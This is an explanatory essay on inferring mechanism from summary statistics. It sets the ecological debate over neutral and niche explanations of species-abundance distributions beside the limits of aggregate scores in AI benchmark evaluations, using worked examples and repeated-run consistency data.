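# Inferring mechanism from aggregate patterns: the species-abundance debate and AI behavioural evaluations

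## What a summary statistic can say about its cause

A summary statistic is a number or curve that condenses many observations, such as an average, a percentage or a histogram. Scientists often try to work backwards from such a summary to the process behind it. This is risky because different processes can produce the same summary. Ecologists learned this from a curve that describes how common or rare each species in a community is. Theories of competition between specialised species and theories based on chance alone both predict roughly the observed curve. People who test AI models face a version of the same problem when a model scores 60 percent on a test, because several quite different processes inside the model could produce that score.

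A mechanism is the process that generates the observed data, described at a stated level of detail. Evidence can establish a mechanism at one level without settling the details at the next. For example, "Trees die at random, and offspring of randomly chosen trees replace them" describes a mechanism at the level of births and deaths, but doesn't specify whether wind or fungus killed a given tree. Similarly, "The model reproduces a memorized answer from its training text" describes a mechanism without specifying where in the network the answer is stored.

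### Counts of species and scores on tests

Ecologists pick a patch of forest or reef, identify every individual above some size, and count the individuals of each species. The species abundance distribution lists how many species in the community have one individual, how many have two, and so on up to the count for the most common species. It doesn't record which species has which count, so it would stay the same if the most common tree and the rarest shrub swapped numbers. Its general shape hardly varies from place to place. In *Species Abundance Distributions*, McGill, Etienne and colleagues (2007) call it one of ecology's oldest and most universal laws that every community has many rare species and just a few common ones.

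*Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution* (Matthews and Whittaker, 2014) identifies the log-series and the lognormal as the most used of the thirty or so formulas that ecologists have proposed for the exact shape. In a log-series, the number of species with *n* individuals is α*x*ⁿ/*n*, where α is a constant that grows with diversity and *x* is a number just below 1. If α is 10 and *x* is very close to 1, the formula gives about 10 species with one individual, 5 with two and 3.3 with three. Species with one individual are always the largest class, and numbers fall steadily from there. In a lognormal, the logarithm of abundance follows a bell curve. To see the bell, ecologists sort species into classes that double in width: one individual, two to three, four to seven, eight to fifteen, and so on. Under a lognormal, the middle classes hold the most species, and few species are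 very common or very rare. The log-series with an α of 10 puts about 10, 8, 8 and 7 species into the first four classes, with no hump.

Ecologists hoped to learn from this list why so many species can live together. One explanation is niche differences, which are differences in species' needs or responses that make each species limit itself more than it limits others. For example, a tree species whose seedlings die mainly from fungi that attack only that species does worse as it becomes common, which leaves room for rarer trees. The rival explanation is drift, which is change in abundance caused only by chance births and deaths. Inferring these processes from a pattern is attractive because a team can count the trees in a forest but can't watch them for ten thousand years. *Fractional abundance and the ecology of community structure* (Kelly, Bowler and colleagues, 2010) says that linking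 process and pattern opens up questions that the scale and complexity of nature otherwise put out of reach. The debate became heated after 2001, when the ecologist Stephen Hubbell published a neutral model, in which every individual has the same chances whatever its species, and showed that it fitted the curve well.

The AI data start as a list of test items, each marked as a success or failure. An aggregate score averages or sums a model's results over many such items, and it too discards their identities. Evaluators usually want to use the score to infer what the model will do elsewhere, such as whether it can reason about problems that weren't on the test, or whether good conduct on a safety test will carry over to real work. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general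 capabilities. Such reports take for granted what psychologists call construct validity. In the definition that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) borrows from psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it sets out to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how a test can fall short of this by leaving out part of the ability in question or by letting something irrelevant influence the score.

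Even a valid test of a capability may not identify the mechanism behind it. Two models may both be able to add but use different procedures. For many purposes the difference does not matter, but it does matter for predicting where the ability will fail, because two procedures that give the same answers on every item of a test can give different answers on the next item.

### What makes a mechanism identifiable

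*Think before you fit* (2025), a guide to fitting models in systems biology, gives a precise condition for whether data could single out one explanation. Let θ stand for a model's unknown settings and P(θ) for the probability distribution of the data under those settings. The model is identifiable if different values of θ always lead to different distributions. If two values θ₁ and θ₂ give P(θ₁) = P(θ₂), no data from that experiment can distinguish them. The definition also applies to whole mechanisms if θ includes a label for the mechanism. A mechanism is then identifiable when no rival under consideration predicts the same distribution of the data collected.

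Whether a mechanism such as drift is identifiable depends on which rival mechanisms it is compared with and what data are used. Adding a rival may make an identifiable mechanism unidentifiable, and measuring something else may change the verdict again. *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens change population-level disease dynamics* (2018) points out that, in disease models, quantities that cannot be distinguished with one kind of measurement may be distinguishable with another, so identifiability is a property of the model together with the data. Adjustable parameters make identification harder. If a drift model has a free immigration rate, a competition model has to differ from it at every possible value of that rate, because a difference at one value proves little.

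Identification can fail because rival mechanisms predict exactly the same data, which modellers call a structural failure. It can also fail because their predictions differ too little for the available sample to show it, which modellers call a practical failure. The two need different remedies. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains that more informative data may overcome a practical failure, but a structural failure remains however much data is collected, unless the new data change what the experiment measures. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) lists two remedies for practical failure: smaller measurement errors and more data points.

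Some models without neutrality predict the same abundance distribution as the neutral model, so a larger count can't distinguish them. In other cases the predictions differ, but the sample is too small to show it. Frank Preston, who proposed the lognormal for species abundances in 1948, described a possible example. He argued that a small sample misses most of the rare species, which hides the left side of the lognormal's hump behind a "veil line". The sample then looks like one from a community with a steadily falling curve, and further collecting should bring the hump into view. *Unveiling global species abundance distributions* notes that later researchers have disputed how general the effect is and whether it exists at all.

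Statistical power is the standard measure of how severe a practical failure is. It is the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If a test had only a 10 percent chance of rejecting drift when competition was at work, a failure to reject drift is almost no evidence against competition. In *When Can Species Abundance Data Reveal Non-neutrality?*, Al Hammal, Alonso and colleagues (2015) calculated power for abundance data by simulating communities that break neutrality in known ways and then testing the neutral model on them. Where species competed, power rose with the strength of the effect and the number of individuals. In principle, a large enough count would reveal any such departure from neutrality, however weak, but the count might be too large to carry out.

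In their other simulations, power did not rise steadily with community size when some species were simply fitter than others. In one set of runs, it was higher at 2,000 individuals than at 5,000 or 20,000. Strong fitness differences let one species take over, and a neutral community with almost no immigration can look the same. Community size also changes the dynamics, so a count of a larger community is not just a larger sample of the same process.

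### Sixty questions out of a hundred

Suppose an AI test has 100 questions. Model A always solves the same 60 and fails the other 40, while Model B has an independent 0.6 probability of solving each question on every attempt. Both average 60 correct answers. An evaluator who runs each model once might see scores of 60 for A and 57 for B. Those scores would give no grounds for thinking that the models work differently, because B's score typically differs from its mean by about five questions.

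Now run both again and keep the results question by question. A solves 60 questions both times. B solves any given question on both runs with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so about 36 questions come out solved twice, 16 failed twice, and 48 solved on one run only. Item-level repetition separates what the average could not. (A column of totals from many runs would do it too, because A's total never moves. The average of that column would not.)

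Two passes over a hundred questions distinguish A from B, but a single pass cannot, however many questions it has. Suppose the questions are drawn at random from a practically endless bank, of which A can solve exactly 60 percent, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If A answers *n* new questions once each, the number it gets right follows the binomial distribution with success probability 0.6. The number for B follows the same distribution, whether *n* is 100 or a million.

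A third model, C, illustrates the practical kind. It solves A's 60 questions with probability 0.999 each and the other 40 with probability 0.0015 each, so it also averages 60. Repeated runs of A and C have different distributions, but over two runs C shows no change on any question about 79 percent of the time. A test that rejects the description of A if any question's result changes therefore has a power of 21 percent. Increasing the number of runs to twenty, with no other change to the measurement, raises the power to 91 percent.

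Real models fall between A and B. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) split the variance of repeated scores into variance between tasks and variance within a task. A's variance would lie entirely between questions and B's entirely within them. They tested five agent set-ups on 108 professional tasks and found that, depending on the set-up, 18 to 46 percent of tasks changed band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

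*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest real counterpart to the example. It gives an AI agent a simulated workday with colleagues played by other AI agents, and has 100 tasks, each run three times. OpenAI's Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, both at their highest reasoning effort, score nearly the same on a single run. The table compares them with what A and B would do over three runs. Its last column gives kappa, which measures how often two runs of the same task agree, scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

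| Model | Average on one run (%) | Solved on all three runs (%) | Solved on one or two (%) | Solved on none (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Model B | 60 | 21.6 | 72 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Astra 6 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 39.0 | 0.72 |
| Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 24.0 | 47.0 | 29.0 | 0.37 |

The three-point gap in the averages is well within the margin of error. The gap in kappa is harder to attribute to noise, since the 95 percent intervals run from 0.61 to 0.82 for Astra 6 and from 0.24 to 0.50 for Opus 5.5. Astra 6 is closer to the fixed pattern of A. Opus 5.5 is more erratic, but it does not match B either, because a model that solved every task with probability 0.47 would succeed on all three runs for only about 10 percent of tasks.

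Repeated runs show how successes are spread over the questions, but not why A solves its particular 60. A may have seen those questions in training, or they may be the ones that some general method can solve. If both accounts predict the same 60 successes on every run, a thousand more runs will not distinguish them. At this finer level of detail, the failure is again structural, and evaluators have to collect a different kind of data.

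The comparison between forests and models has limits. An evaluator can restart a model as often as the budget allows, whereas an ecologist cannot restart a forest from the same seedlings. Ecologists, however, have more precise hypotheses to compare. They can compute the exact probability of a given sample under neutral theory, as Al Hammal and colleagues point out, while "the model reasons its way to the answer" assigns no probabilities until someone turns it into a definite prediction. Without such a prediction, it is hard even to tell which of the two failures one is facing, and so whether more data of the same kind would help or a different kind is needed. That is the practical question in each of the cases that follow, four from ecology and five from AI.

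## How drift and competition predict nearly the same distribution

Preston's lognormal began as a description of data. He sorted counts of birds and moths into doubling classes, which he called octaves, and found that the number of species per octave formed a hump. Preston (1962) wrote in *The Canonical Distribution of Commonness and Rarity* that a large enough collection of individuals from many species often tends toward a lognormal. This observation does not explain why abundances follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

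In 1975 the theoretical ecologist Robert May explained the lognormal distribution of species abundances using almost no ecology. A population's size next year is its size this year times a growth factor, which depends on conditions such as weather, food and disease. After many years, its size is the starting size times all the growth factors since. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities, none of which dominates, is approximately normal whatever the distribution of each one, so abundance is approximately lognormal. To extend this from one species to a whole community, we also have to assume that the species are separate draws from roughly the same distribution, but not that they compete or differ in any lasting way.

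George Sugihara reached the same curve from competition in 1980. His model treats a community's resources as a stick, and the first species uses all of it. Each later species takes over part of an existing niche, breaking one piece of the stick in two, and the larger fragment is on average about three quarters of the piece. If a species' abundance is proportional to its final share of resources, each abundance is the total times a series of fractions, so its logarithm is again a sum. *A Random Categorization Model for Hierarchical Taxonomies* points out that repeated random subdivision of any collection tends toward a lognormal for this reason, although Sugihara argued against a purely statistical explanation. He also wanted to explain the width of the bell. In Preston's "canonical" lognormal, the number of species determines the width, though many real communities fit this poorly. The central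 limit theorem does not determine the width, but sequential splitting links it to the number of species, because a community with more species has gone through more splits.

Not every model of resource division fits the observed abundances. In 1957 Robert MacArthur proposed that resources are divided like a stick broken at random into all its pieces at once, which predicts abundances much more even than those observed. Bowler and Kelly (2010), in *The general theory of species abundance distributions*, call the resulting curve "a dismal failure".

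### Sixteen species with two histories

A small example shows how closely the two routes can agree. A resource of 1,000 units, each supporting one individual, is divided in four rounds, and each round splits every piece 3:1. The first round gives pieces of 750 and 250, and the second gives 562.5, 187.5, 187.5 and 62.5. After the fourth there are 16 pieces, one for each species, and a piece's size depends only on how many of its four splits gave it the larger share.

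The drift model starts instead with 16 interchangeable species of 62.5 individuals each. In each of four periods, every species gets its own coin toss. Heads multiplies its abundance by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.5.

| Larger shares, or good periods, out of four | Abundance | Number of species |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 316 | 1 |
| 3 | 105 | 4 |
| 2 | 35 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |

The table is exact for the splitting history and holds on average for the coin-toss history. Each round of splitting multiplies a piece's size by 3/4 or 1/4. It also doubles the number of pieces, which halves their average size. Relative to that average, a piece's size is therefore multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5, the same factors as in the coin tosses.

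The two processes agree only on average, so they can be told apart in principle. A single run of coin tosses gives exactly 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 species less than 1 percent of the time, so an ecologist with fifty replicate forests could distinguish the processes by counting each forest once. But ecologists rarely have that many replicates, and a more realistic splitting process, with ratios that vary from split to split, would also produce counts that vary from forest to forest. A later census of the same forest would be more useful. If the niches stay as they are, the species with 316 individuals stays near 316, whereas another coin toss would take it to 475 or 158.

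The coin tosses are not drift, although both are luck. Suppose that each individual independently leaves either two offspring or none, with equal chances. A species with 316 individuals then typically changes by about 18 in a generation, or 6 percent, while a species with 4 individuals changes by about 2, or 50 percent. The coin changes both by 50 percent because it affects every member of a species at once, as a drought might. All species face the same odds, but their luck is environmental. (Repeated censuses of real forests show how much this kind of luck matters there.)

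Luck of this kind also keeps spreading abundances further apart. After 100 periods, a species one standard deviation above the middle of the bell would outnumber a species one standard deviation below it by about 59,000 to 1. In *Neutral Theory and Relative Species Abundance in Ecology*, Volkov, Banavar and colleagues make the general objection that the lognormal's variance grows without bound when it is used as a model of change over time. The objection doesn't apply to static models such as Sugihara's, but a theory based on chance needs some process that counteracts the spreading.

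### Hubbell's two-level model

In Hubbell's theory, new species keep arising as drift removes existing ones. The larger of the theory's two levels is the metacommunity, the regional pool from which immigrants reach a local community. It has a fixed number of individuals, *J*ₘ. When one dies, a newcomer immediately replaces it. With a small probability *ν*, the newcomer belongs to a new species. Otherwise, it is the offspring of an individual picked at random. Matthews and Whittaker explain that the resulting abundance distribution depends on a single number, *θ*, which is proportional to both *J*ₘ and *ν*. This number is the same quantity as the α of the log-series.

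The log-series follows from a balance of births and deaths, which Volkov and colleagues work out without even fixing the total number of individuals. Let each individual give birth at rate *b* and die at rate *d*. A species with *n* individuals then gains one at rate *bn* and loses one at rate *dn*. Write P(*n*) for the proportion of species with *n* individuals. In a steady state, as many species move up from *n* to *n* + 1 as move down from *n* + 1 to *n*:

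*bn* P(*n*) = *d*(*n* + 1) P(*n* + 1)

With *x* = *b*/*d*, this gives P(*n* + 1)/P(*n*) = *x* · *n*/(*n* + 1). Multiplying these ratios together from *n* = 1 cancels nearly all the factors, leaving P(*n*) proportional to *x*ⁿ/*n*. Speciation adds new species that start with one individual each, and *x* must be slightly below 1 or the metacommunity would grow without limit. For *θ* = 50 and a million individuals, *x* is 0.99995.

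Bowler and Kelly give an intuitive reason for the 1/*n* factor. A species leaves its abundance class whenever one of its members dies or reproduces. A species with 100 individuals therefore leaves its class about 100 times as fast as a species with one, so fewer species are in the higher class at any moment.

The second level is the local community, which has a fixed number of individuals, *J*, and gains new species by immigration instead of speciation. When an individual dies, an immigrant replaces it with probability *m*, and the more common a species is in the metacommunity, the more likely the immigrant is to belong to it. With probability 1 − *m*, the replacement is the offspring of a local individual. If *m* is 0, drift eventually leaves a single species. If *m* is 1, the local community is a random sample of the metacommunity and follows a log-series. The distribution for any *m* is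 called the zero-sum multinomial because each death makes room for exactly one recruit. The table gives the numbers of species that Volkov and colleagues' formula predicts for 20,000 trees and a *θ* of 50, with the log-series as the limit at *m* = 1.

| Individuals per species | *m* = 1 | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 19 | 10 |
| 2–3 | 41 | 22 | 11 |
| 4–7 | 37 | 26 | 12 |
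| 8–15 | 35 | 30 | 14 |
| 16–31 | 34 | 32 | 17 |
| 32–63 | 31 | 31 | 20 |
| 64–127 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| 128–255 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| 256–511 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 512–1,023 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 1,024 or more | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All species (before rounding) | 300 | 232 | 149 |

Less immigration hardly changes the number of common species, but it removes many of the rare ones, so the distribution peaks at intermediate abundances. Rare species are more likely to die out locally, and they take longer to return because they tend to be rare in the region too.

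Bell's *Neutral Macroecology* lists the lognormal among the patterns that neutral models produce. Hubbell's model gives a lognormal-like local distribution at intermediate immigration rates, but never an exact lognormal. A lognormal is symmetric on this scale of doubling classes, but in the column for *m* = 0.01, the peak class has 22 species, the class three steps above it has 7 and the class three steps below it has 14. The model's extra rare species give a small chance of telling the two curves apart.

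A shortage of rare species relative to the log-series does not help much to tell drift from competition, because competition can also produce it. If a species grows faster when it is rare, it soon moves up out of the lowest abundance classes. In the balance equation, a higher birth rate at small *n* raises P(*n* + 1) relative to P(*n*). So the shortage might come from slow immigration, which does not depend on niches, or from an advantage of rarity, which niche differences produce. Volkov and colleagues, including Hubbell, mention this alternative and conclude that fitting such abundance curves does not adequately test the theory behind them.

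### Competition in species-rich communities

Simulations had already suggested that complicated niche models and simple neutral models give similar curves. Chisholm and Pacala (2010), in *Niche and neutral models predict asymptotically equivalent species abundance distributions*, proved that as diversity grows without limit, the abundance distribution in one strong niche model takes the same form as in a model with no niches. In their niche model, each species in the metacommunity belongs to one of several separate niches, and species within a niche behave neutrally.

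A community divided into niches can have nearly the same abundance distribution as a neutral one when each niche holds many species. Suppose there are ten niches of equal size, each with a *θ* of 5. Each niche contributes 5*x*ⁿ/*n* species with *n* individuals, and together they contribute 50*x*ⁿ/*n*, which is the log-series of a single neutral metacommunity with a *θ* of 50. No species can outgrow its niche, but when a niche holds many species, few of them come near that limit. If each niche holds only one species, the abundances match the sizes of the niches.

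Chisholm and Pacala concluded that neutral processes drive the pattern of relative abundance in diverse communities, even where niches are strong. They added that neutral theory cannot explain where the high diversity comes from, and that a good fit to the neutral model is not evidence that niches are absent. In a 2011 follow-up, *Theory predicts a rapid transition from niche-structured to neutral biodiversity patterns*, they simulated the same kind of model at different speciation rates. As the rate rose, the community switched abruptly from depending almost entirely on niches for its diversity to being statistically indistinguishable from a neutral community. They therefore expect the neutral model to approximate tropical forests and the niche model to approximate temperate ones, with few ecosystems in between.

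Haegeman and Etienne replied in *Independent species in independent niches behave neutrally* that the 2010 result is an artefact of the assumed niches. The niches do not overlap, so species in different niches never compete. Within a niche that holds many species, each one is such a small part that its gains barely reduce the abundance of any other, so all the species are effectively independent. They then built a model of species that do not interact at all. It is equivalent to Chisholm and Pacala's model at high diversity, and it gives the neutral distribution at every level of diversity.

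This reply disputes the conclusion that neutral processes must be responsible for the curve, but not the proof. It also adds another process that produces the same distribution. But it does not settle what happens when species with different needs do compete, as neighbouring trees do for light.

D'Andrea, Gibbs and O'Dwyer (2020), in *Emergent neutrality in consumer-resource dynamics*, simulated such a case, with 50 species competing for 50 resources. In one version, each species has a favourite resource and consumes all the others at the same lower rate. Without favourites, the model is neutral and gives a log-series. They strengthened the preferences step by step and tested whether a log-series still fitted. The test rejected the log-series in more than half of the communities only when species consumed their favourite resource more than four times as fast as any other. In communities with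 more species, the preferences had to be even stronger for the test to reject it that often.

In D'Andrea and colleagues' explanation, competition for resources pushes each species back toward its equilibrium abundance, while chance births and deaths push it away. If the return to equilibrium takes about as long as drift would take to drive a species extinct, the community looks neutral even though its species differ. The difficulty in detecting those differences is practical, and they note that the threshold for looking neutral depends partly on the power of the test. Data on what the species consume would easily distinguish such a community from a neutral one. On a scale where 1 means identical diets, a truly neutral community observed for one average species lifetime, about 250 generations, would score between 0.992 and 0.996. Communities of specialists that scored about 0.85 still passed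 as neutral half the time when tested on abundance alone.

In the most extreme version of this model, each species lives on its own resource and nothing else, so the species are fully independent. Yet their abundances cluster tightly around their equilibrium and look nothing like a log-series. Independence therefore produces the neutral curve only if each species' abundance drifts widely on its own, which bears on Haegeman and Etienne's argument.

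Ecologists also use "emergent neutrality" for a process in which competition makes species similar. Matthews and Whittaker describe models that place species along a niche axis, such as a range of body sizes, where species compete more strongly the closer together they are. The species gather in clumps rather than spacing out evenly, and competition is strongest in the gaps between clumps. Niche differences separate the clumps, but species within a clump are nearly equivalent, so drift and immigration largely determine which of them are common. The clumps can last for thousands of generations.

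Some measurements other than the shape of the curve could distinguish the explanations. In *Ecological Equivalence*, Doncaster (2009) simulated one neutral community and two kinds of niche community. All three had humped distributions with a long tail of rare species, but the niche communities held more than twice as many individuals in the same area. This is because identical species compete with each other as strongly as with their own kind, while species with different niches compete with each other less. To use this difference in the field, an ecologist would need to know how many individuals the area would hold if the species were identical. That depends on how fast the species would reproduce without crowding, which ecologists can seldom determine from field data.

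### How much detail survives in the curve

So many models agree on the curve that the agreement itself calls for an explanation. Frank and Bascompte (2019), in *Invariance in ecological pattern*, look for it in what happens when many influences add up. The total of a hundred dice follows a bell curve, and so does the total of many coins. Once the two totals have the same mean and variance, the curves give almost no clue as to which came from dice. Frank and Bascompte argue that common ecological patterns lose most details of the underlying processes in the same way. For a local community they derive a distribution in which the probability of abundance *n* is proportional to

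(1/*n*) · exp[−*λn* + *a* ln *n* − *α*(ln *n*)²]

(Here *α* is a new constant, unrelated to that of the log-series.) If *a* and *α* are zero, this is the log-series. If *λ* is zero and *α* is positive, it is the lognormal. With all three parameters included, it matches the zero-sum multinomial almost perfectly over realistic settings of Hubbell's model. The formula describes the most random distribution possible, on the scale of ln *n*, given the average abundance and the average and variance of its logarithm. Any process that fixes those three quantities and is otherwise random should produce the same curve, whether or not its species are identical. This explains why rival processes can agree, but Frank and Bascompte admit that nobody would have been likely to pick these three constraints without knowing the answer from neutral theory.

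In *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity*, Pueyo, He and Zillio (2007) started from the opposite assumption to Hubbell's, letting every species follow its own ecological rules, and still obtained the familiar patterns. They similarly concluded that neutral models are only a subset of the plausible models that produce these patterns. They attributed the 1/*n* to the differences between species cancelling out. Bowler and Kelly accept the 1/*n* but reject this explanation, tracing it instead to the biological fact that individuals come from other individuals. Where that fact doesn't apply, the 1/*n* disappears. For example, the number of alien species found at *n* sites around the world falls exponentially with *n*, without the 1/*n*, because the alien species already at a site do not give rise to new ones. The abundance curve therefore carries some information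 about process, namely that births and deaths occur in proportion to numbers and that something limits the total, but this is true both of communities that drift and of those that compete.

Alroy, in *Three models of ecological community assembly*, is more optimistic about what the curve can reveal. His three simple models of population change produce distributions that are easy to tell apart, so a count could rule some of them out. For example, the log-series results if turnover rates are the same for all species and constant over time, while another curve results if the rates differ between species. But a match with the log-series would not establish equal rates, because models outside Alroy's three can also produce it. In *A minimal model for microbial biodiversity can reproduce experimentally observed ecological patterns*, microbes with different diets settle into a stable equilibrium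 without drift. Their abundances fit a log-series as long as the species fall into families whose members have similar metabolisms, but the distribution loses its long tail without those families.

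## Fitting rival models to tree and reef counts

Much of the argument over whether drift or competition better explains real abundance curves has concerned a 1,000-by-500-metre (50-hectare) plot of tropical forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Hubbell and the botanist Robin Foster set up the plot in 1980. *BCI 50 ha Plot 1982-2005 Census Data* (Condit, Hubbell and Foster, 2024) lists six censuses up to 2005. In each census, field crews tagged, measured, mapped and identified every tree and shrub with a trunk at least 1 centimetre thick at breast height. In the first, nine of the roughly 300 species made up half of all individuals, while the rarer half of the species made up only 0.6 percent.

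The plot became the standard test case partly because its census misses so few species. Rival curves differ most for the rarest species, which a small sample tends to miss. In the 1990 census, only 17 of 303 species had a single stem. Hubbell had also developed his theory with this forest in mind, and the data are public, so his critics could fit their own curves to the same trees. Most early fits used only trunks at least 10 centimetres thick, which leaves about 21,000 trees out of some 240,000 stems.

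### One forest, two curves

In his 2001 book, Hubbell fitted the curve for these trees using an immigration rate *m* of 0.1 and a diversity number *θ* of 50. Nobody yet had a formula for the zero-sum multinomial, so he estimated its shape by running simulations.

Two years later, McGill (2003), in *A test of the unified neutral theory of biodiversity*, asked whether the neutral curve fitted better than a plain lognormal on several data sets, including Barro Colorado and counts of North American breeding birds. The neutral curve would have had to fit better about 95 percent of the time to show that the theory added something, but it did not do so even in a majority of cases.

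Volkov and colleagues replied within months with the formula that Hubbell had lacked. They objected that McGill's simulations might have stopped before reaching equilibrium, and that the bird analysis added up five years of counts from the same sites as if they were independent. They refitted both curves to 21,457 trees of 225 species at Barro Colorado. They measured misfit by chi-square, which is the squared difference between the observed and predicted number of species in each abundance class, divided by the predicted number and summed over all classes. The neutral curve fitted slightly better, with a chi-square of 3.20 against 3.89 for the lognormal.

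The two camps fitted nearly the same neutral curve. McGill's best fit had an *m* of 0.079 and a *θ* of 48.5, and Volkov and colleagues' had an *m* of 0.1 and a *θ* of 47.2. They reached different verdicts because they scored the comparison differently.

Both chi-square scores are also much lower than their degrees of freedom (11 for the neutral fit and 9 for the lognormal), which a correct model's score should roughly match. Volkov and colleagues give the probability that data from a correct model would lie this close to its curve as 1.23 percent for the neutral fit and 8.14 percent for the lognormal. The smaller figure is therefore not extra evidence for neutrality. Neither model was close to being rejected, and their scores differ by only 0.69.

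The low scores are partly due to how Volkov and colleagues sorted the species. They followed Preston in splitting species that fall on the boundary between two classes. Half of the species with one individual go into the first class, and the other half go into the second, along with half of the species with two individuals. This smooths out some of the random scatter, but it can also create a hump. The log-series with an *α* of 10 has about 10, 8, 8 and 7 species in its first four doubling classes. Preston's method changes these to 5, 7.5, 7.1 and 7.0, so a distribution that falls steadily appears to rise first.

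Sorting species into classes also discards information. Connolly, Dornelas and colleagues (2009), in *Testing species abundance models*, point out that a chi-square test treats species as the sample, although field crews sampled individuals. The test therefore has 225 data points for Barro Colorado instead of 21,457. When they compared the two approaches on reef counts, treating individuals as the sample made estimates of misfit about twice as precise and detected a significant misfit in 23 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when species were the sample.

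Researchers also disagreed about how to count free parameters. Volkov and colleagues counted one for the neutral curve and three for the lognormal, and took this as further support for neutrality. The neutral curve had only one because, once they had chosen *m*, they used the known totals of trees and species to fix *θ*. They left the lognormal's height, position and width free. If they had required the lognormal to match the same two totals, it would also have had one free parameter. In their reef analysis, Connolly and colleagues counted two for each model.

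McGill called the lognormal the more parsimonious null hypothesis, which puts the burden of proof on the neutral model. Volkov and colleagues preferred neutral theory as the null because its parameters stand for births, deaths and immigration. In *Null versus neutral models*, Gotelli and McGill argue that ecologists have to choose between presenting the neutral model as a true account of how a forest works, which requires showing that it outperforms a simpler model, and using it as a null hypothesis, which requires stating the alternative. They also warn that choosing *m* to give the best fit biases the test towards accepting neutrality, because the parameter absorbs some of the discrepancy that the test is supposed to detect.

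Conclusions about Barro Colorado kept changing. According to Mutshinda (2008), Etienne and Olff found that the lognormal fit slightly better in 2004 and that the neutral curve fit equally well or slightly better in 2005, while Williamson and Gaston rejected both, also in 2005. Mutshinda doubts that such small differences in fit will advance the field. Volkov and colleagues had themselves found that the lognormal fit slightly better at Pasoh, a forest plot in Malaysia.

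Earlier neutral fits assumed that the regional species pool follows a log-series and adjusted its diversity to suit the local counts. A better approach is to measure the pool. Ostling, Weinberger and Riley (2013), in *Tests of neutral theory predictions for the Barro Colorado Island tree community*, took each species' regional abundance from more than 50 plots around the Panama Canal. With this measured pool, the neutral model could match the island's species count and abundance curve only if immigration was unrealistically low. Figueroa, Ostling and Condit (2018), in *Regional abundance data allows for new tests of the neutral model*, extended the test to 35 years of censuses. Using the abundance curve, they could reject the neutral model only in the later censuses. When they compared each species with its own predicted abundance, they could reject the model in every census, and 12 species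 departed from their predictions throughout. The species that departed from their predictions were often not in the abundance classes where the curve fitted badly. Both results come from conference abstracts, but they illustrate how much the earlier good fits depended on an unmeasured regional pool.

### How often the test would have caught competition

Al Hammal and colleagues applied their power calculation to artificial forests matched to this plot. It estimates the chance that a test of the neutral model on one census would detect competition that favours rare species, if the trees on the plot do compete that way.

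They began with a non-neutral community of about the same size as the real one and simulated it until its diversity settled down. They found the values of *θ* and *m* that made its abundances most probable under the neutral model. To judge whether this fit was good enough, they generated 1,000 neutral communities with those values and fitted the model to each. They rejected neutrality if fewer than 5 percent of these neutral communities fitted worse than the non-neutral one. They repeated this for at least 100 non-neutral communities, and the share of rejections was the power of the test.

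In the competition model, a species with *n* of the *J* trees produces local offspring in proportion to *n* · exp(−*cn*/*J*). If *c* is zero, all trees produce offspring at the same rate. If *c* is 10, a species that makes up a tenth of the forest produces only about 37 percent as many offspring per tree as a very rare one. Another model leaves out this kind of competition and gives each species a fixed fitness, with a parameter *k* that controls how much fitness varies among species. A *k* of 0.0001 means fitnesses typically differ from the average by 1 percent.

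Al Hammal and colleagues combined each model with two regional pools, one that follows a log-series and one in which all species are equally common. They adjusted the pool's diversity and the immigration rate until the artificial forests matched the real one in number of species and in the Shannon index, a measure of diversity that also rises as abundances become more equal. Without this match, an artificial forest would be easy to reject and would reveal nothing about Barro Colorado. The table gives the power for every setting that could match the island.

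| How species differ | Regional pool | Strength | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition favours rare species | Log-series | *c* = 0.1 | 0.00 |
| | | *c* = 1 | 0.02 |
| | | *c* = 10 | 0.00 |
| Competition favours rare species | Even | *c* = 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Fixed fitness differences | Log-series | *k* = 0.0001 (two fits) | 0.00 and 0.02 |
| Fixed fitness differences | Even | *k* = 0.0001 | 1.00 |
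| | | *k* = 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | | *k* = 1 | 1.00 |

With competition and a log-series pool, the test almost never rejected neutrality, however strong the competition. The test is designed to wrongly reject about 5 percent of truly neutral forests, so it rejected forests with competition no more often than neutral ones. This happened because the model was matched to the real forest, where abundances are very unequal. Competition makes abundances more equal, so more recruits have to come from the log-series pool to restore the inequality. The required immigration rate rises from 0.24 when *c* is 0.1 to 0.60 when *c* is 10. At the higher rate, most new trees are immigrants, and the forest resembles a random sample from a pool that looks neutral.

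Fitness differences with an even pool gave the opposite result, and the test rejected neutrality every time. The fitter species tend to take over the forest, while immigration from the even pool keeps bringing the others back. Both forces can be strong and still cancel out in the number of species and the Shannon index, but they produce a curve whose shape doesn't fit neutral theory. The even pool partly explains the rejections, since it is itself a departure from neutral theory. Al Hammal and colleagues admit that such a pool has little empirical support and include it as an extreme case.

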